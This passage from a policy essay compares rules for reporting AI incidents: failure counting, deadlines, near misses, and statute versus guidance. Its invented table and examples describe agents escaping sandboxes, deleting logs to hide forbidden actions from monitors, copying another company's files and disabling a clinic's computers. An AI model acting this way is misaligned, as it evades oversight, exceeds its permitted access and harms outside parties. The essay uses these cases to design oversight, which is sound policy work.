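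Like the banks, AI companies could avoid adding incidents together by describing their causes differently. A drafter could reduce that risk by also counting together failures of the same safeguard, whatever their causes. It is easier to establish that the network filter failed three times than that it failed three times for the same reason. Grouping by cause would still matter when one skill defeats several safeguards in turn.

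A reporting threshold set at a fixed number of failures penalises the developer that tests most. Three failures in a million runs are much less worrying than three in a hundred. The developer should therefore record how many runs it carried out, and failures that red-teamers provoked on purpose should not count towards the total.

Some problems have no separate events to count. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that made this figure reportable would require a report every week. Gomez and colleagues suggest that authorities instead look for an abnormal change in the rate, as financial firms do with fraud losses. This would first require agreed categories of harm and continuous monitoring.

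The same idea could be useful inside a laboratory. If 1 percent of agents normally try to alter their own logs and the figure rises to 5 percent with a new model, the increase is worth reporting even if no single attempt was serious.

### When discovery starts the clock

The 48-hour deadline that California's experts recommended could still produce late reports if it ran from a company's formal conclusion. If the company took three weeks from the first good evidence to reach that conclusion, its report would be due later than under a 15-day deadline that ran from the evidence.

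The reporting period could start when any employee knows facts that support a reasonable belief that a reportable event has occurred. It should not start with every automated alert, because many alerts are false and people have to sort through them. The developer would also need a time limit for reviewing serious alerts. Otherwise, a company with a large backlog would have longer to report than one that checked its alerts the same day.

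The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume the company has already found the root cause, because they lead to unreliable reports or unrealistic demands on staff. That is a good reason to require less in the first report. Sidhu and colleagues propose an initial report, follow-ups and a final one, linked by a number that the authority assigns. The first report would identify the system, how someone was using it, the main harms and their approximate size, and the suspected causes. The developer would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown.

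Even an incident's dates need definitions. In its draft template for high-risk systems, the European Commission asks when an incident started, ended and was detected. Sidhu and colleagues point out that an incident could "end" when engineers fix the system or when the harm stops, and the two may be months apart.

Deadlines can also vary with severity, as they do under SB 53 and the EU Code. A drafter could keep the 24-hour limit for imminent danger and set a 48-hour limit for other serious events.

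### Whether near misses should stay voluntary

The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels. It distinguishes incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event, from information sharing, in which companies and others exchange knowledge continuously. It fears that if the law makes too many events reportable, companies will be less willing to share early warnings.

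The forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow definition. They also have some experience with voluntary sharing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have shared information through the forum under an agreement signed in March 2025, and may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. The forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no examples, so outsiders cannot judge how important the improvements were.

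In May 2026 the forum still shared information only among those six companies and was exploring how to exchange it with governments. If one member told the other five about a near miss, California or a company like Hugging Face would not necessarily hear about it. Gomez and colleagues add that developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard before it causes harm and also have the least incentive to report it. This is the main argument for making some of these reports compulsory.

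Other proposals go further than the forum's. According to Sidhu and colleagues, some researchers want developers to report every incident and near miss, whatever its severity. They note that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Wei and Heim recommend several reporting systems for people who see different parts of the problem. The FAA, for example, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for pilots, technicians, air traffic controllers and others. An AI version might have separate channels for laboratory staff, companies that build on a model, and users.

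*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules that may turn out badly. If that is the law's purpose, a definition limited mostly to actual harm serves it poorly, because the government could collect little evidence until people had been hurt.

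A flood of reports can hide the important ones, as the forum says, but the authority does not need a separate report on each minor failure. If ten developers each sent a log every quarter, the authority would receive 40 documents a year, however many blocked escape attempts they listed. With a standard, machine-readable format, analysts could search all the logs for one faulty tool or one type of attack. The authority would still need staff who understood the entries because, as the forum warns, a duty to report does not by itself create the capacity to respond.

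A detailed report could reveal trade secrets, such as how a company trains or protects its models. California's law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. According to the text on Counsel Stack, officials must also "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and to the developer's cybersecurity before sharing a report. The forum's members already describe vulnerabilities to their direct competitors under an agreement that protects intellectual property, so it must be possible to explain a failure without revealing much of commercial value.

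The objection is stronger when the developer has not yet fixed the flaw. A report that explains how to break out of a sandbox would help an attacker. The developer could at first report only that the sandbox failed and what the model reached, then supply the technical details after fixing the flaw.

**Deterring tests.** A developer that has to report whatever its tests uncover may test less, or choose easier tests. The concern is plausible because doctors who fear lawsuits are less willing to report mistakes. But companies have other reasons to test, including the EU Code and their own frameworks. A drafter can also reduce the risk by not requiring prompt reports of failures that stay inside a test. The law could allow penalties for missing or false logs but not for failures that a developer records honestly.

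The forum makes a similar point about sharing. If telling others about a problem triggers a reporting duty, companies will say less. The duty should therefore depend on the event and on what the company knows about it. A company that discovers an escape would owe the same report whether or not it had told the forum.

### Six events under three rules

Under an actual-harm rule, a developer reports an event that has caused death, injury or serious damage to property. Under a could-cause-harm rule, it also reports an event that could have done so. A tiered rule might have three parts, with illustrative figures:

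- **Prompt reports.** The developer has 48 hours to report actual harm, the loss of every safeguard, or a named event. The named events are theft of weights, a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, a model acting on an outside system without authorisation, and a model deceiving its developer's monitoring outside a test of deception.
- **Periodic logs.** Every quarter the developer lists failures that another safeguard contained, along with the number of test runs. It gives failures that testers provoked as totals.
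- **Repeated events.** The developer must report within 48 hours if the same safeguard fails, or the same cause recurs, three times in 90 days. Failures that testers provoked on purpose do not count.

The six events below are invented.

| Event | Actual-harm rule | Could-cause-harm rule | Tiered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In a hacking test, an agent tries to reach the internet, and the sandbox blocks it | No report | Arguable | Quarterly log |
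| 2. In another test, an agent gets through the sandbox's network filter, and monitoring stops it before it reaches an outside system | No report | Probably a report | Quarterly log |
| 3. The same filter fails twice more within 90 days, and monitoring stops the agents both times | No report | Probably a report for each failure | Prompt report after the third failure |
| 4. A coding agent working inside the company deletes log entries to hide a forbidden action from its monitors | No report | Arguable | Prompt report |
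| 5. An agent leaves a test and copies files from another company's server without damaging anything | No report | Probably a report | Prompt report |
| 6. An agent leaves a test and disables a clinic's computers, and a patient suffers an injury as a result | Report | Report | Prompt report |

The actual-harm rule is the easiest to apply, but it covers only the sixth event. By then the authority has missed five chances to ask about the filter, the monitoring and how the developer runs its tests.

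The could-cause-harm rule covers at least four events. The uncertain cases are a problem because one of them, an agent trying to leave its sandbox, is likely to be very common. If two companies each run 10,000 agents in hacking tests and 2 percent try to leave the sandbox, a cautious company would file 200 reports and a less cautious one would file none. The authority could not tell from those numbers which company had the safer model.

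Under the tiered rule, the same 200 attempts would fill a few lines in a log. The rule still requires prompt reports for four of the six events, so it would not spare companies much work when something serious happens. Its main advantage is that two companies with the same facts should usually reach the same answer.

The third event shows why repeated events trigger a prompt report. A developer that repairs the filter properly after the first failure will probably never have to file one. It has to explain itself only if the repair did not work or nobody made one.

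The second event shows a weakness in the rule, because it may stay in a log for up to three months while other developers use the same filter. The developer could warn other members of the Frontier Model Forum the same day through the Forum's voluntary channel. The rule also depends on the developer's claim that its monitoring was independent of the filter. If one stolen password could have defeated both, the second event was closer to a loss of every safeguard than a reader of the log would think.

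### What belongs in statute and what in guidance

The parts of the tiered rule that create a duty belong in the statute. These include who must report, the named events, the general standard, the duty to keep logs, the existence of a trigger for repeated events, and the deadlines and when they start. Guidance cannot impose any of them on a company that disagrees, as the NRC's lawyers pointed out in 1990 about a deadline.

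The protections for companies also need to be in the statute. If the authority promised only in guidance that it would not penalise companies for what they wrote in their logs, it could withdraw the promise in the next edition. Companies' lawyers would know this and edit the logs to reduce the risk of penalties.

Some details need legal force but will probably change. Nobody yet has the data to say whether three failures in 90 days is the right trigger, or whether a log should cover a month or a quarter. The statute could let the Office of Emergency Services set these figures by regulation after public comment. It could also let the office add named events but let only the legislature remove them. The office could then respond to a new kind of incident without waiting for a bill, but could not quietly narrow the reporting duty.

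Under SB 53, officials can only advise the legislature on who must report, according to a California Assembly analysis. That makes sense, because the legislature should decide who can face penalties. But going through the legislature would be too slow for updating a list of reportable events, since methods of escape may change several times a year.

Worked examples like the six above belong in guidance. The guidance can also explain which facts support a reasonable belief, how to judge whether two failures share a cause, what evidence shows that two safeguards are independent, and how to describe a failure without revealing a trade secret. Officials will need to revise this advice often as they read the first logs. A company with an unusual system should be free to show that it complied with the statute in another way.

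The statute should also provide that guidance cannot excuse a report the statute requires. Otherwise one careless example about a sandbox could give developers a reason not to report incidents, as the NRC staff's remark about "parts on the shelf" gave operators a reason not to report defects in installed parts.

The statute also needs to require developers to warn any organisation whose systems a model has entered. A developer's lawyers may worry that such a warning will be used against the company in a lawsuit, and guidance that only encourages warnings is unlikely to change their minds.
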